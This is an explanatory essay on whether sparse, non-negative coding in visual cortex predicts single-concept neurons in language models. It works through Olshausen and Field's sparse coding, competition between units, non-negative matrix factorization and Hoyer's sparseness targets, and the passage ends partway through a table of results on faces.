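# Does sparse, non-negative coding in sensory cortex predict single-concept units in language models?

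## The prediction and the six conditions it rests on

Sparse coding is the theory that sensory areas of the brain represent each image or sound through a few active neurons in a large population, while the rest stay nearly silent. It is close to Horace Barlow's efficient coding hypothesis. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* explains that, under this hypothesis, a neural code uses the fewest nerve impulses that will carry a given signal. Neural activity is also non-negative, because a neuron can only fire or stay silent, so it can add to the description of an input but not subtract from it.

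Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also consist of many small units, and for any given word most of those units have little effect. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, want to know whether each unit stands for one concept. Sensory cortex uses sparse, non-negative activity, and in codes of that kind single units come to stand for single things, such as an edge at one angle or a part of a face. Trained language models also have sparse and often positive activations, so it seems that each of their units should stand for one concept.

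Others have already defended parts of this inference. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), treats sparsity as a link between brains and AI. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions about the data and the number of units, non-negative activity and a preference for low activity force each unit to follow exactly one of the variables behind the data. The older models of cortex rest on assumptions of their own. The argument from cortex to language models therefore depends on how well both sets of assumptions match the way a language model works.

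The prediction could also be right for reasons other than sparse coding. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, based on preliminary audits. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. If that figure holds, the prediction is roughly right for that model, but whether sparse coding explains why depends on the assumptions.

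### Firing rates and receptive fields

A neuron in the brain sends signals as spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Spikes vary little in size, but the number a neuron sends does vary, so physiologists usually describe its activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. This rate cannot be negative.

A neuron in sensory cortex also has a receptive field, the pattern of input that drives it. For *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018), Tang, Zhang and colleagues showed two macaques 2,250 patches of natural photographs. They recorded about a thousand neurons in each animal's primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to process most visual signals, by measuring the glow of a protein that brightens as a neuron fires. One neuron responded most when the lower rim of a cat's eye fell on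 its small part of the visual field. Tests with artificial patterns confirmed that the neuron preferred the curve of the rim, regardless of the cat.

### The MLP block and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) processes every token separately. Neither block replaces the vector; each adds to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the vector after layer i as

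r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the attention block and m(i) the output of the MLP block. This running sum is the residual stream.

An MLP block contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has input weights, a list with one number for every entry of the residual stream. The neuron multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the total is large when the stream resembles the pattern in the weights. An activation function then reshapes the total. A simple one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, much as a firing rate stops at zero. What comes out is the neuron's activation. Finally, the neuron has output weights, a fixed vector of its own. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe its effect compactly: it adds its activation times that one vector to the residual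 stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, neuron k with input weights w_k, output weights v_k and activation function f computes

h_k = f(w_k · r),

and the whole block adds m = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + … to the stream. Many current models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two signals and can be negative.

A neuron's activation is analogous to a firing rate, and its input weights resemble a receptive field, though only the first layers receive anything close to raw text. In deeper layers, a neuron's activation depends on everything earlier layers have written to the residual stream.

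The choice of which numbers inside the model to treat as units also matters. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage meaningful quantities to line up with single neurons. Nothing comparable acts on individual entries of the MLP block's output. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that this explains a difference they measured in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit is set to its average value. Sets built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than sets built from entries of the MLP output.

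### Monosemantic, polysemantic and axis-aligned

A monosemantic unit, such as the Titanic neuron that Cammarata describes, responds to one concept. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

"Axis-aligned" is defined relative to a list of sources, the underlying causes that generate the data. Suppose that pictures vary only in how much dog and how much car they contain, and we plot each one on a graph with dog on one axis and car on the other. A code is axis-aligned if one unit's activity is proportional to the amount of dog and another's to the amount of car. The units can be in any order, and each can be multiplied by any positive factor. If one unit follows dog plus car and the other follows car alone, the code is not axis-aligned, even though it holds exactly the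 same information, since subtracting the second unit from the first recovers the amount of dog.

In an artificial data set, the experimenter chooses the sources and can check for alignment directly. Nobody has a list of the sources of human language, so researchers studying language models have to rely on judgements about concepts, which are hard to make precise. The Titanic neuron, for example, also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but its only effect on the output is to add "John". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, point out that whether a neuron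 is labelled polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept, though they too find some neurons that are genuinely polysemantic.

The inference from cortex also assumes that biological neurons each respond to one kind of feature, which is true of only some of them. Early studies of artificial networks borrowed neuroscience's neuron doctrine, the view that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers then found neurons that respond to several kinds of feature in both artificial and biological networks.

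### Three things called sparse

The word "sparse" can mean three different things. An input may contain few of the possible sources, as a photograph shows few of the objects in the world. A code may use few of its units for any one input, which neuroscientists call population sparseness. And a unit may be active for few of the inputs it receives, which they call lifetime sparseness. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* defines both terms.

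A four-unit code is enough to separate all three. Suppose a picture can contain a dog, a car, a tree or a door, and units a, b, c and d encode four pictures. Each group of digits in the table gives the four units' activities for one picture, and one out of four counts as few.

| Code | Things in each picture | Activities for pictures 1 to 4 | Few things per picture? | Few units per picture? | Each unit on few pictures? |
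|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per thing | one | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | yes | yes | yes |
| All units but one | one | 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | yes | no | no |
| One busy unit | one | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 | yes | yes | no (unit a) |
| One loud picture | one | 1111, 0000, 0000, 0000 | yes | no (picture 1) | yes |
| One unit per combination | three | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | no | yes | yes |

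The code with one unit per thing and the code with one unit per combination have identical activity, so measuring activity alone cannot distinguish them. In the combination code, unit a might respond to a picture of a dog, a car and a tree together, and no unit stands for a dog. Sparse activity in a language model is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model's units follow single sources.

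*Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* gives a standard formula for both kinds of sparseness in units:

S = (1 − A²/Q) / (1 − 1/n),

where n is the number of responses, A their average and Q the average of their squares. Applied to all units for one picture, it measures population sparseness; applied to one unit across all pictures, it measures lifetime sparseness. S is 1 when a single response differs from zero and 0 when all responses are equal. In the code with one busy unit, every picture scores a perfect 1 for population sparseness, while unit a, with responses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, scores about 0.22 for lifetime sparseness.

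The two kinds of sparseness are not wholly independent. If one counts only the responses that pass a threshold, the average fraction of units that respond to an image must equal the average fraction of images that a unit responds to, because both equal the fraction of all unit-image pairs that pass. Tang and colleagues reported that in one monkey an image drove on average 0.49% of the neurons above half of their own peak response, and that the average neuron passed half its peak for 0.49% of the images. They took this as a sign that the two kinds of sparseness go together, but the averages would have matched in any case. Only the spread across neurons and across images could have revealed a difference.

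Claims about language models also mix these senses. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This is a loose form of population sparseness, in which few neurons matter much for a given token but the others need not be at zero.

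A follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. As for lifetime sparseness, neurons in experts looked unusually selective on the tokens that the model routes to them, but in two models a generic clustering of the tokens made the neurons look almost as selective. Part of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the inputs beforehand. inneratom-ai had not yet run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

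### The six conditions

Theories that predict one unit per source assume more than sparse, non-negative activity. Their assumptions can be summarized as six conditions, which concern the data (1 and 2), the pressures on the code (3 and 4) and the units that carry it (5 and 6). No single theory requires all six. For instance, Olshausen and Field's model of V1 allows negative activity, and Zhou and Klindt's theorem does not require competition between units. A missing condition therefore weakens the argument from cortex but does not refute the prediction.

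1. The sources are sparse. If many sources were present in every input, a unit for a frequent combination might serve as well as a unit for each source.

2. The sources are non-negative and add up. A unit that cannot go below zero can follow such a source directly, whereas a source that takes both signs would need two units.

3. Activity is costly. A cost favours codes that describe an input with little activity; in the brain the cost is energy, and Tang and colleagues cite a proposal that it should keep fewer than 1% of the neurons in any area substantially active at once.

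4. The code must preserve its input. Without this demand the cheapest code would be silence, which is why sparse coding, in the account of *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, combines the least possible activity with the greatest possible fidelity.

5. There are enough units for the sources. With too few, some units may have to serve several sources, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) treats polysemantic neurons as a logical consequence of superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. V1 looks well supplied, with at least 200 neurons for every one that brings it input from the thalamus, according to Tang and colleagues, although that ratio counts inputs and the number of sources is unknown.

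6. Units compete to explain the input. If an active unit did not quieten others with similar receptive fields, several units could respond to a source that one of them already covers; in cortex, inhibitory connections can do the quietening.

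## Sparse coding of natural images: Olshausen and Field

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the model that made sparse coding a standard account of visual cortex. They wanted to explain simple cells, the V1 neurons whose responses depend almost linearly on the light and dark in their part of the visual field. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, list three properties of these cells. A simple cell's receptive field is localized, meaning it covers one small region. It is oriented, meaning strips where light excites the cell lie beside parallel strips where dark does, so the cell responds best to a line or edge at that angle. It is also bandpass, meaning the cell responds only to detail of a certain coarseness, within a range of one to two octaves. An octave is a doubling of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per unit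 of distance.

### Why principal components do not give edges

Several groups had already tried to derive such fields with principal component analysis. This method finds patterns at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variance in the data as possible. On small patches of natural photographs, it produces patterns that spread over the whole patch, and few look like any known receptive field in cortex.

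The method fails because it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. In natural images these correlations depend mainly on the distance between the two pixels and hardly at all on their location. They therefore don't single out any part of the patch, and the components are waves that cover all of it. An edge is also a sum of waves, but its waves have many frequencies and line up at a single place. Pairwise correlations capture the strength of each frequency but not this alignment. In another paper from the same year, Olshausen and Field checked this using noise that had the same strength at each frequency as natural images but no alignment, and therefore no edges. The resulting components looked identical to those from natural images.

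Pairwise statistics also don't capture orientation. Olshausen and Field took a picture of squiggly lines and generated a new one with the same statistics for every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, but the lines disappeared. When they instead matched the statistics of whole three-by-three blocks of pixels, the new picture had short oriented strokes like those in the original.

### The cost function

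Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), describe an image patch as a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = a_1 φ_1(x, y) + a_2 φ_2(x, y) + …

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of one pixel. Each φ_i is a basis function, a pattern of light and dark the size of the patch, and the coefficient a_i is the amount of that pattern in this image. The basis functions form a dictionary, with one pattern per unit, and a_i is the activity of unit i. The basis functions stay the same from image to image while the coefficients change.

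A good code, in this model, is one with a low value of

E = Σ_xy [I(x, y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i / σ).

The first term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, so it makes the code preserve its input. The second term penalizes activity by applying S to each coefficient, where σ sets the scale. λ sets how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy.

Olshausen and Field tried three penalties and got similar results with all of them. To show what the penalties have in common, the table compares the total penalty for two units when one carries all the activity and when they share it equally. The units' squared activities must add up to 1, and σ is set to 1.

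| Penalty S(x) | Activities 1 and 0 | Activities 0.71 and 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| −exp(−x²) | −1.37 | −1.21 |
| log(1 + x²) | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| absolute value of x | 1.00 | 1.41 |

In every row, the penalty is lower when the activity is concentrated in one unit. The penalties can also be interpreted as prior beliefs about how the coefficients are distributed, so that minimizing E means finding the most probable coefficients for the image. The absolute value corresponds to an exponential distribution and log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy distribution. Both have a sharp or narrow peak at zero and long tails, so a coefficient is usually small and occasionally large.

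Olshausen and Field used sparseness as a way to make the coefficients as statistically independent as possible. They followed Barlow's argument about entropy, a measure in bits of how unpredictable a quantity is. If units carry some of the same information, their separate entropies add up to more than the entropy of the whole code. One way to reduce this overlap is therefore to lower the entropy of each unit while keeping the total information fixed, and a unit that is nearly always close to zero has low entropy. This approach works only if a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe any one image. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have this property, meaning that their sources are sparse.

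### Two loops: settling and learning

The model minimizes E in two nested loops. In the inner loop the basis functions stay fixed, and the coefficients for one image change until they settle. Leaving aside constant factors, each follows the rule

rate of change of a_i = b_i − Σ_j C_ij a_j − (λ/σ) S′(a_i / σ).

The value b_i measures how well the image matches the pattern φ_i. It is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products. C_ij is the same calculation for two patterns and measures how much they overlap. The middle term therefore reduces a unit's activity when units with overlapping patterns are active, so units compete. The last term, in which S′ is the slope of the penalty, pulls the coefficient towards zero.

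The outer loop updates the basis functions. Once the coefficients have settled, the model subtracts the reconstruction from the image and adds a small fraction of the difference to each basis function, in proportion to its coefficient. It averages these changes over many images. It also rescales each basis function so that all coefficients keep the same variance. Without this rescaling, the basis functions could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would lower the sparsity penalty without making the code sparser in a useful sense.

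### What the model learned

Olshausen and Field first ran the algorithm on artificial images whose sources they had chosen. In the first set, the sources were single pixels, each switched on independently with a strength that was usually close to zero. In the second, they were gratings, which are stripes across the whole image. In the third, they were small striped patches that overlapped and so were not orthogonal. Starting from random basis functions, the algorithm recovered the true components in all three cases. These tests are the clearest evidence for axis-aligned units in the model, because they are the only ones in which the sources were known.

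For the main experiment, Olshausen and Field cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Coarse patterns account for most of the variance in such photographs, so minimizing squared error would mostly fit those patterns. To prevent this, they first filtered the photographs to even out the variance across frequencies. The filter also removed the finest detail. The model had 192 basis functions and used the penalty log(1 + x²). The functions were updated after every 100 patches and stabilized after about 400,000 patch presentations.

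All but a few coarse learned functions were localized, and the functions were oriented and selective for scale. Together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. Their bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 in simple cells, and their length averaged 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 times in simple cells. A basis function is not quite a receptive field, so Olshausen and Field also mapped each unit's response to single spots of light, as a physiologist might. These fields closely resembled the basis functions, though Olshausen and Field add in the companion paper that the fields were somewhat smaller because sparseness makes each unit more selective.

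Learning also made the code sparser. With the random starting patterns, the coefficients had an entropy of 4.6 bits and a kurtosis of 7.0. Kurtosis is high when a quantity is usually close to zero and occasionally very large, and on this scale it is zero for a bell curve. After training, the entropy was 4.0 bits and the kurtosis 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. Sparse activity alone doesn't show that a pattern is meaningful. The random patterns correspond to nothing in a photograph, yet their coefficients were already sparser than a bell curve, which Olshausen and Field attribute to the penalty.

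### Explaining away

An overcomplete code has more units than the input has dimensions, so it can describe the same image exactly in many ways. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, argue for the extra units on statistical grounds, because they allow a closer approximation to the distribution of the data. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, point out that the sparseness penalty selects among the possible descriptions, because it recruits only the basis functions that an image needs. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, describe the resulting competition as "explaining away", meaning that once one unit accounts for part of the image, that part no longer drives the others.

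A made-up image of two pixels, with brightnesses 0.8 and 0.6, shows the effect. Three units have the patterns in the table below. The patterns of A and B overlap by 0.8, those of B and C by 0.6, and those of A and C not at all. The penalty is the absolute value of each unit's activity, multiplied by λ = 0.1, and the squared error is halved, as in the equations that Paiton and colleagues use. Each unit's activity is then its match with the image, minus what the other units subtract, minus 0.1, or zero if the result is not positive.

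| Unit | Pattern | Match with the image | Activity without competition | Activity with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without competition, all three units are active, and their weighted sum is (1.42, 1.04), nearly twice as bright as the image. With competition, unit B subtracts 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from unit A's match. That leaves 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so A becomes inactive, as does C for the same reason. The reconstruction is then (0.72, 0.54), slightly too dim because of the penalty. A and C together could reproduce the image exactly with activities of 0.8 and 0.6, but their total activity would be 1.4, whereas B alone can do so with an activity of 1.

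No choice of weights can produce the same result in a single feedforward pass without interaction between the units, at least if each unit takes one weighted sum of the pixels and its activity never falls as that sum rises. Unit B should be silent whenever the image contains only A's pattern, however bright it is. B's weight on the first pixel therefore cannot be positive, or a bright enough first pixel would switch B on. The same argument with C's pattern rules out a positive weight on the second pixel. But without a positive weight, B will not respond to its own pattern. B's activity must therefore depend on whether A or C already accounts for the image, which requires input from the other units or further steps of computation.

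Paiton and colleagues measured how competition affects units' responses in networks trained on natural images. They changed the input in directions that kept its match with a unit's own pattern constant. A unit that depends only on this match would respond identically to all such images. In the sparse coding networks, the response fell in nearly all of the directions relevant to the data, and the effect grew as the networks became more overcomplete. Competition therefore makes a unit more selective than its pattern alone would suggest. In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field proposed that competition might also explain why real simple cells deviate slightly from linear behaviour.

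This matters for language models because the neurons within one MLP block do not inhibit each other, and the units in a sparse autoencoder usually don't either. Anything like explaining away in a transformer has to happen across layers, or training has to arrange the weights so that little of it is needed.

### Signed units that stand for edges

The coefficients in the 1996 model can be negative. A unit whose pattern is light on the left and dark on the right also describes the reverse edge, through a negative coefficient, and all three penalties are the same for either sign. Non-negativity therefore played no part in producing localized, oriented fields. The artificial tests did not need it either. In the set made of single pixels, the sources took both signs, and signed units recovered them. Simple cells were the original reason to expect single-source units from sparse, non-negative coding,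 but they support only the role of sparsity. Evidence for the role of non-negativity has to come from models in which activity cannot be negative, such as those that learn the parts of faces.

Firing rates cannot be negative, so a model with signed units must be converted before it can be compared with cortex. The usual method is to count each signed unit as two neurons with opposite patterns, one for each sign. Cammarata's poles split the neurons of a language model in the same way. This causes no problem for a unit that represents an edge and its reverse, because the two are clearly related. But splitting a language model's neuron this way doesn't show whether its two signs are related.

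The second limit on the analogy is that the units stand for edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Each of Olshausen and Field's patches covers about a thousandth of its photograph, so it seldom contains a whole object, and nothing would lead a code for such patches to develop a unit for dogs or cars. The code also does not separate the edges of objects from other edges. *V1 neurons are tuned to perceptual borders in natural scenes* (Papale et al., 2024) shows two patches that both contain a border between light and dark, only one of which people marked as the border of an object. The local pattern of light and dark is not enough to distinguish the two.

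A sparse code can find the simple components of its input, but how closely those components resemble human concepts depends on the input. Olshausen and Field left the extension to higher visual areas, where neurons respond to more complex shapes, to future work. A deep layer of a language model receives much richer input than a patch of pixels, so concepts are more plausible as components there, but the results in V1 do not test this.

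### The fit with measured receptive fields

Some of the most favourable evidence that the model matches real simple cells comes from animals raised with abnormal visual input, whose receptive fields develop differently. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, trained three sparse coding models on simulated versions of six such conditions. In every condition, all three models reproduced the changes that experimenters had seen. This is a harder test than matching normal fields, because the theory must correctly predict how a change in input alters them. Since all three models passed, the rearing experiments don't distinguish between them.

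Sparse coding was less successful at predicting the shapes of normal fields. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, measured the fields of 70 simple cells in macaques by showing rapid sequences of gratings and correlating them with the cells' spikes. Ringach then fitted each field with a Gabor function, a set of stripes that fades out from the centre, and compared the fits with the predictions of sparse coding and of independent component analysis, a closely related method. Both predicted more stripes than the real cells had, and neither produced blob-shaped fields. These fields are common in monkey V1 and respond to a coarse spot of light, with only weak sensitivity to angle.

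One fix was to change the penalty. The function log(1 + x²) is almost flat near zero, so it barely penalizes very small coefficients, and many units can stay slightly active. In 2007 Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer published a model that instead limits the number of active units. It learned blobs and long edge detectors as well as the familiar striped fields. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese credit it as the first sparse coding model to match the measured shapes quantitatively. They also mention a model that kept a penalty on total activity but had four times as many units as pixels. It learned the same variety of shapes, although nobody had yet compared them quantitatively with the recordings. Too few units may therefore explain the missing blobs as much as the wrong kind of penalty does.

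In the 1996 learning rule, the change in one connection depends on the error of the whole reconstruction, and so on the activities and patterns of all the other units. Olshausen and Field had argued that a network could supply this information by feeding the reconstruction back to its input. Zylberberg and colleagues doubted that a cortical synapse has access to it, and built a network called SAILnet in which every change depends only on the two units that a connection joins, or on a single unit's own firing. Inhibition between two units grows when they fire together more often than a target rate. A unit's input weights move towards the images that make it fire, and its threshold rises when it fires too often.

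SAILnet used 1,536 spiking units to describe patches of 256 pixels, with about 75 spikes per patch on average, and it learned blobs, striped fields and long edges. Its units emit only one kind of spike, so their activity is non-negative, unlike that of Olshausen and Field's units or Rehn and Sommer's. The comparison with macaques is limited because the fitting procedure worked for only 116 of the 250 recorded fields. Zylberberg and colleagues also showed only that SAILnet's fields span the same range of shapes as the macaque fields, not that each shape is equally common in both.

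A third repair replaces the sum, because a nearer object in a photograph hides what is behind it rather than adding to it. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, compared two models that differ only in how they combine patterns. One adds them, while the other gives each pixel the value of whichever active pattern is strongest there, which roughly imitates one object covering another. The second model used fewer active units and learned a much higher share of blob-like fields, close to the share in macaques. The result held in every control experiment, including ones that fixed both models at the same level of sparseness.

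Sources therefore add up only approximately in the images on which the account rests. Additivity may hold better in a transformer, where each block adds its output to the residual stream, although that does not guarantee that the concepts in a text combine by addition. The blobs also do not prove that V1 has adapted to occlusion. Bornschein and colleagues acknowledge that additive models can produce many blob-like fields at certain settings of sparseness and overcompleteness, and they found that filtering the images beforehand also changes the shapes.

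## Non-negative codes and parts: Lee and Seung, then Hoyer

Olshausen and Field's model penalizes activity but lets it be positive or negative, whereas non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) has no activity penalty and forbids negative numbers. In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung used NMF to learn the parts of faces and the topics of encyclopedia articles. They connected the method with the brain by noting that firing rates cannot be negative and that a synapse does not switch between exciting and inhibiting its target.

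### Factorizing by multiplication

NMF starts from a table of non-negative numbers V, with one row per pixel and one column per image. It looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to V:

V ≈ WH.

Each column of W is a pattern the size of an image, so W is the dictionary. Each column of H lists how much of each pattern one image contains, so H holds the units' activities. Neither W nor H may contain a negative number, which is stricter than requiring only the activities to be non-negative.

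Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, give two rules for reducing the squared error. Both tables start with positive entries, and the rules then rescale them:

H ← H × (WᵀV) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (VHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

The multiplication and division signs work entry by entry, and ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns. The first rule multiplies each unit's activity by how well its pattern matches the image, divided by how well it matches the current reconstruction. If the pattern matches the reconstruction better than the image, the unit is too active and its activity falls. The reconstruction includes what the other units contribute, so units with overlapping patterns compete, as they do in Olshausen and Field's model. The factor is never negative, so the activity cannot become negative. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises under these rules, although the result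 may be the best only among nearby solutions.

A made-up example shows what the rules do to pictures with two pixels, the upper for the eyes and the lower for the mouth. One picture contains only a mouth, (0, 1), and another only eyes, (1, 0). The dictionary starts with a whole face, A = (1, 1), and a pair of eyes, B = (1, 0). A signed code could keep this dictionary because a mouth is A minus B, but NMF cannot subtract. The table shows the steps for the mouth picture, starting from activities of 1 and 1. The eyes picture already equals B, so its activities stay at 0 and 1.

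| Step | Pattern A | Activity of A | Activity of B | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 4 |
| First update of H | (1, 1) | 0.33 | 0 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.56 |
| Second update of H | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Update of W | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |

In the first update, A's match is 1 with the picture and 3 with the reconstruction, so its activity falls to a third. B has no match with the picture, so it becomes inactive. After the second update, only a change in the dictionary can reduce the error further, because A lights up the eyes whenever it is active and no other unit can darken them. The second rule multiplies the upper pixel of A by 0 and the lower pixel by 2, so A changes from a whole face to a mouth. A picture with both parts is now the sum of B and half of A.

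The same reasoning applies to larger images. If a pixel is black in some image, every unit active for that image must have a zero at that pixel, or the reconstruction will be too bright there. Images that lack a part therefore keep that part out of the patterns of units that represent other parts.

### Parts of faces and topics of articles

Lee and Seung's face experiment used 2,429 hand-aligned frontal photographs, each 19 by 19 pixels, and allowed 49 patterns. W and H together hold about 137,000 numbers, compared with about 877,000 in V, so the method can approximate V well only by finding regularities in the faces.

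Lee and Seung compared NMF with two other ways of factorizing the same table. Vector quantization, which describes each image by a single pattern, learned 49 whole-face prototypes. Principal component analysis also learned patterns that covered the whole face, many with no obvious visual meaning. It used all of them for every image, with positive and negative contributions cancelling one another. NMF learned small patches that resembled mouths, noses and other parts, with several versions of each in different places or shapes. Each face used some of these patches and left others at zero, even though nothing in the method rewarded zeros.

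Most pixels in the patches were also zero. A pattern that covers little of the image is "sparse" in another sense, separate from how often the unit is active. Lee and Seung considered both kinds of sparseness crucial for learning parts.

Lee and Seung also applied independent component analysis, a close relative of sparse coding, and obtained whole faces when they made the activities as independent as possible. They explained that the parts of a face tend to occur together, so a method that assumes independence suits them badly. Olshausen and Field had used sparseness as a route to independence, but for faces, aiming for independence leads away from parts.

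For the second experiment, Lee and Seung counted words in 30,991 articles from the Grolier encyclopedia. They left out the 430 most common words and kept the next 15,276. Each column of V now held the word counts for one article, and each of the 200 columns of W was a semantic feature, a list of word frequencies. One feature had high weights for "supreme", "court" and "justice", and another for "president", "senate" and "congress". The article on the Constitution of the United States was largely a sum of the two.

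The word "lead" had a high frequency in two features. In one it appeared with "metal", "copper" and "steel", and in the other with "person", "rules" and "law". Two units therefore separated two meanings that the input had merged into a single count. This fits the prediction about language models, but the second feature is hard to name because its most frequent words were "person", "example", "time" and "people". The result is better evidence that NMF can separate meanings than that each unit stands for one concept.

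Lee and Seung did not claim that non-negativity is enough to produce parts. They expected NMF to fail on objects seen from very different viewpoints or with many moving joints, and thought such objects would need several layers of hidden units. They also noted that NMF learns nothing about the "syntactic" relations between parts.

### Poor alignment, and the ON and OFF split

In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (2004), Patrik Hoyer showed that NMF can fail to find parts in much less difficult data. When he repeated the experiment on Lee and Seung's faces, NMF again produced parts, but on a second collection, the ORL faces, it produced whole faces. Li and colleagues had found this in 2001, and the main explanation was that the ORL photographs were less well aligned.

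The other failure concerns natural images, the data that gave Olshausen and Field their edges. After filtering, a pixel's value shows whether it is lighter or darker than its surroundings, so it can be negative, and NMF cannot take it as input. Hoyer therefore split each value x into two channels:

ON = max(x, 0), OFF = max(−x, 0), so that x = ON − OFF.

A pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.3 in the ON channel and 0 in the OFF channel, while a pixel of −0.2 becomes 0 and 0.2. No information is lost, and neither channel is ever negative. Similarly, some cells in the retina signal light and others signal dark. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer, 2009) describes the procedure for patches of 12 by 12 pixels, which become lists of 288 numbers.

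A unit can then represent an edge without negative weights. For an edge that is light on the left and dark on the right, it needs positive ON weights on the left and positive OFF weights on the right. The reverse edge needs a second unit. Trained neurons are split into poles after learning, but Hoyer split the input before learning, so the learned units could combine the two channels freely.

NMF learned round blobs, although it could have built edges. At least half of the 288 values in every patch are zero, so a lack of zeros in the data does not explain the missing edges. A likelier reason is that a row of blobs adds up to an edge, and NMF does not penalize using several units where one would do.

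A small test in Hoyer's *Non-negative Sparse Coding* (2002) supports this explanation. Hoyer made 3-by-3-pixel images from ten patterns: six single bars, horizontal and vertical, and four double bars. NMF found all six single bars when given six units, but missed some of them when given ten. The single bars can rebuild every image perfectly, so the reconstruction error doesn't determine what the extra units should represent. When Hoyer added a penalty proportional to total activity, ten units recovered all ten patterns.

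Because Hoyer had scaled all the patterns to the same overall strength, a double-bar unit incurs a smaller penalty than the two single-bar units it replaces. Olshausen and Field's penalties favoured one active unit over two for the same reason. In this test, extra units were useful only when activity was penalised.

### Sparse activity gives whole faces

In the 2004 paper, Hoyer replaced the cost with a fixed target. The experimenter chooses a level of sparseness, and the algorithm has to meet it. For a list x of n numbers, the measure is

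sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|x_i| / √Σx_i²) / (√n − 1).

Hoyer's sparseness measure, like the earlier measure S, is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is active, but the two differ slightly in between. For example, the responses 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 0.17 on Hoyer's measure and 0.22 on S. Hoyer could set a target sparseness for each pattern across its pixels, for each unit's activity across the images, or for both.

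| Data | Sparseness target | What the units looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Well-aligned faces | none | parts |
| Well-aligned faces | patterns, 0.8 | parts |
| Well-aligned faces | patterns, 0.2 | patterns spread over the face |
| Well-aligned faces | activities, 0.8 | whole faces |
| Less well-aligned faces | none | whole faces |
| Less well-aligned faces | patterns, up to 0.75 | parts |
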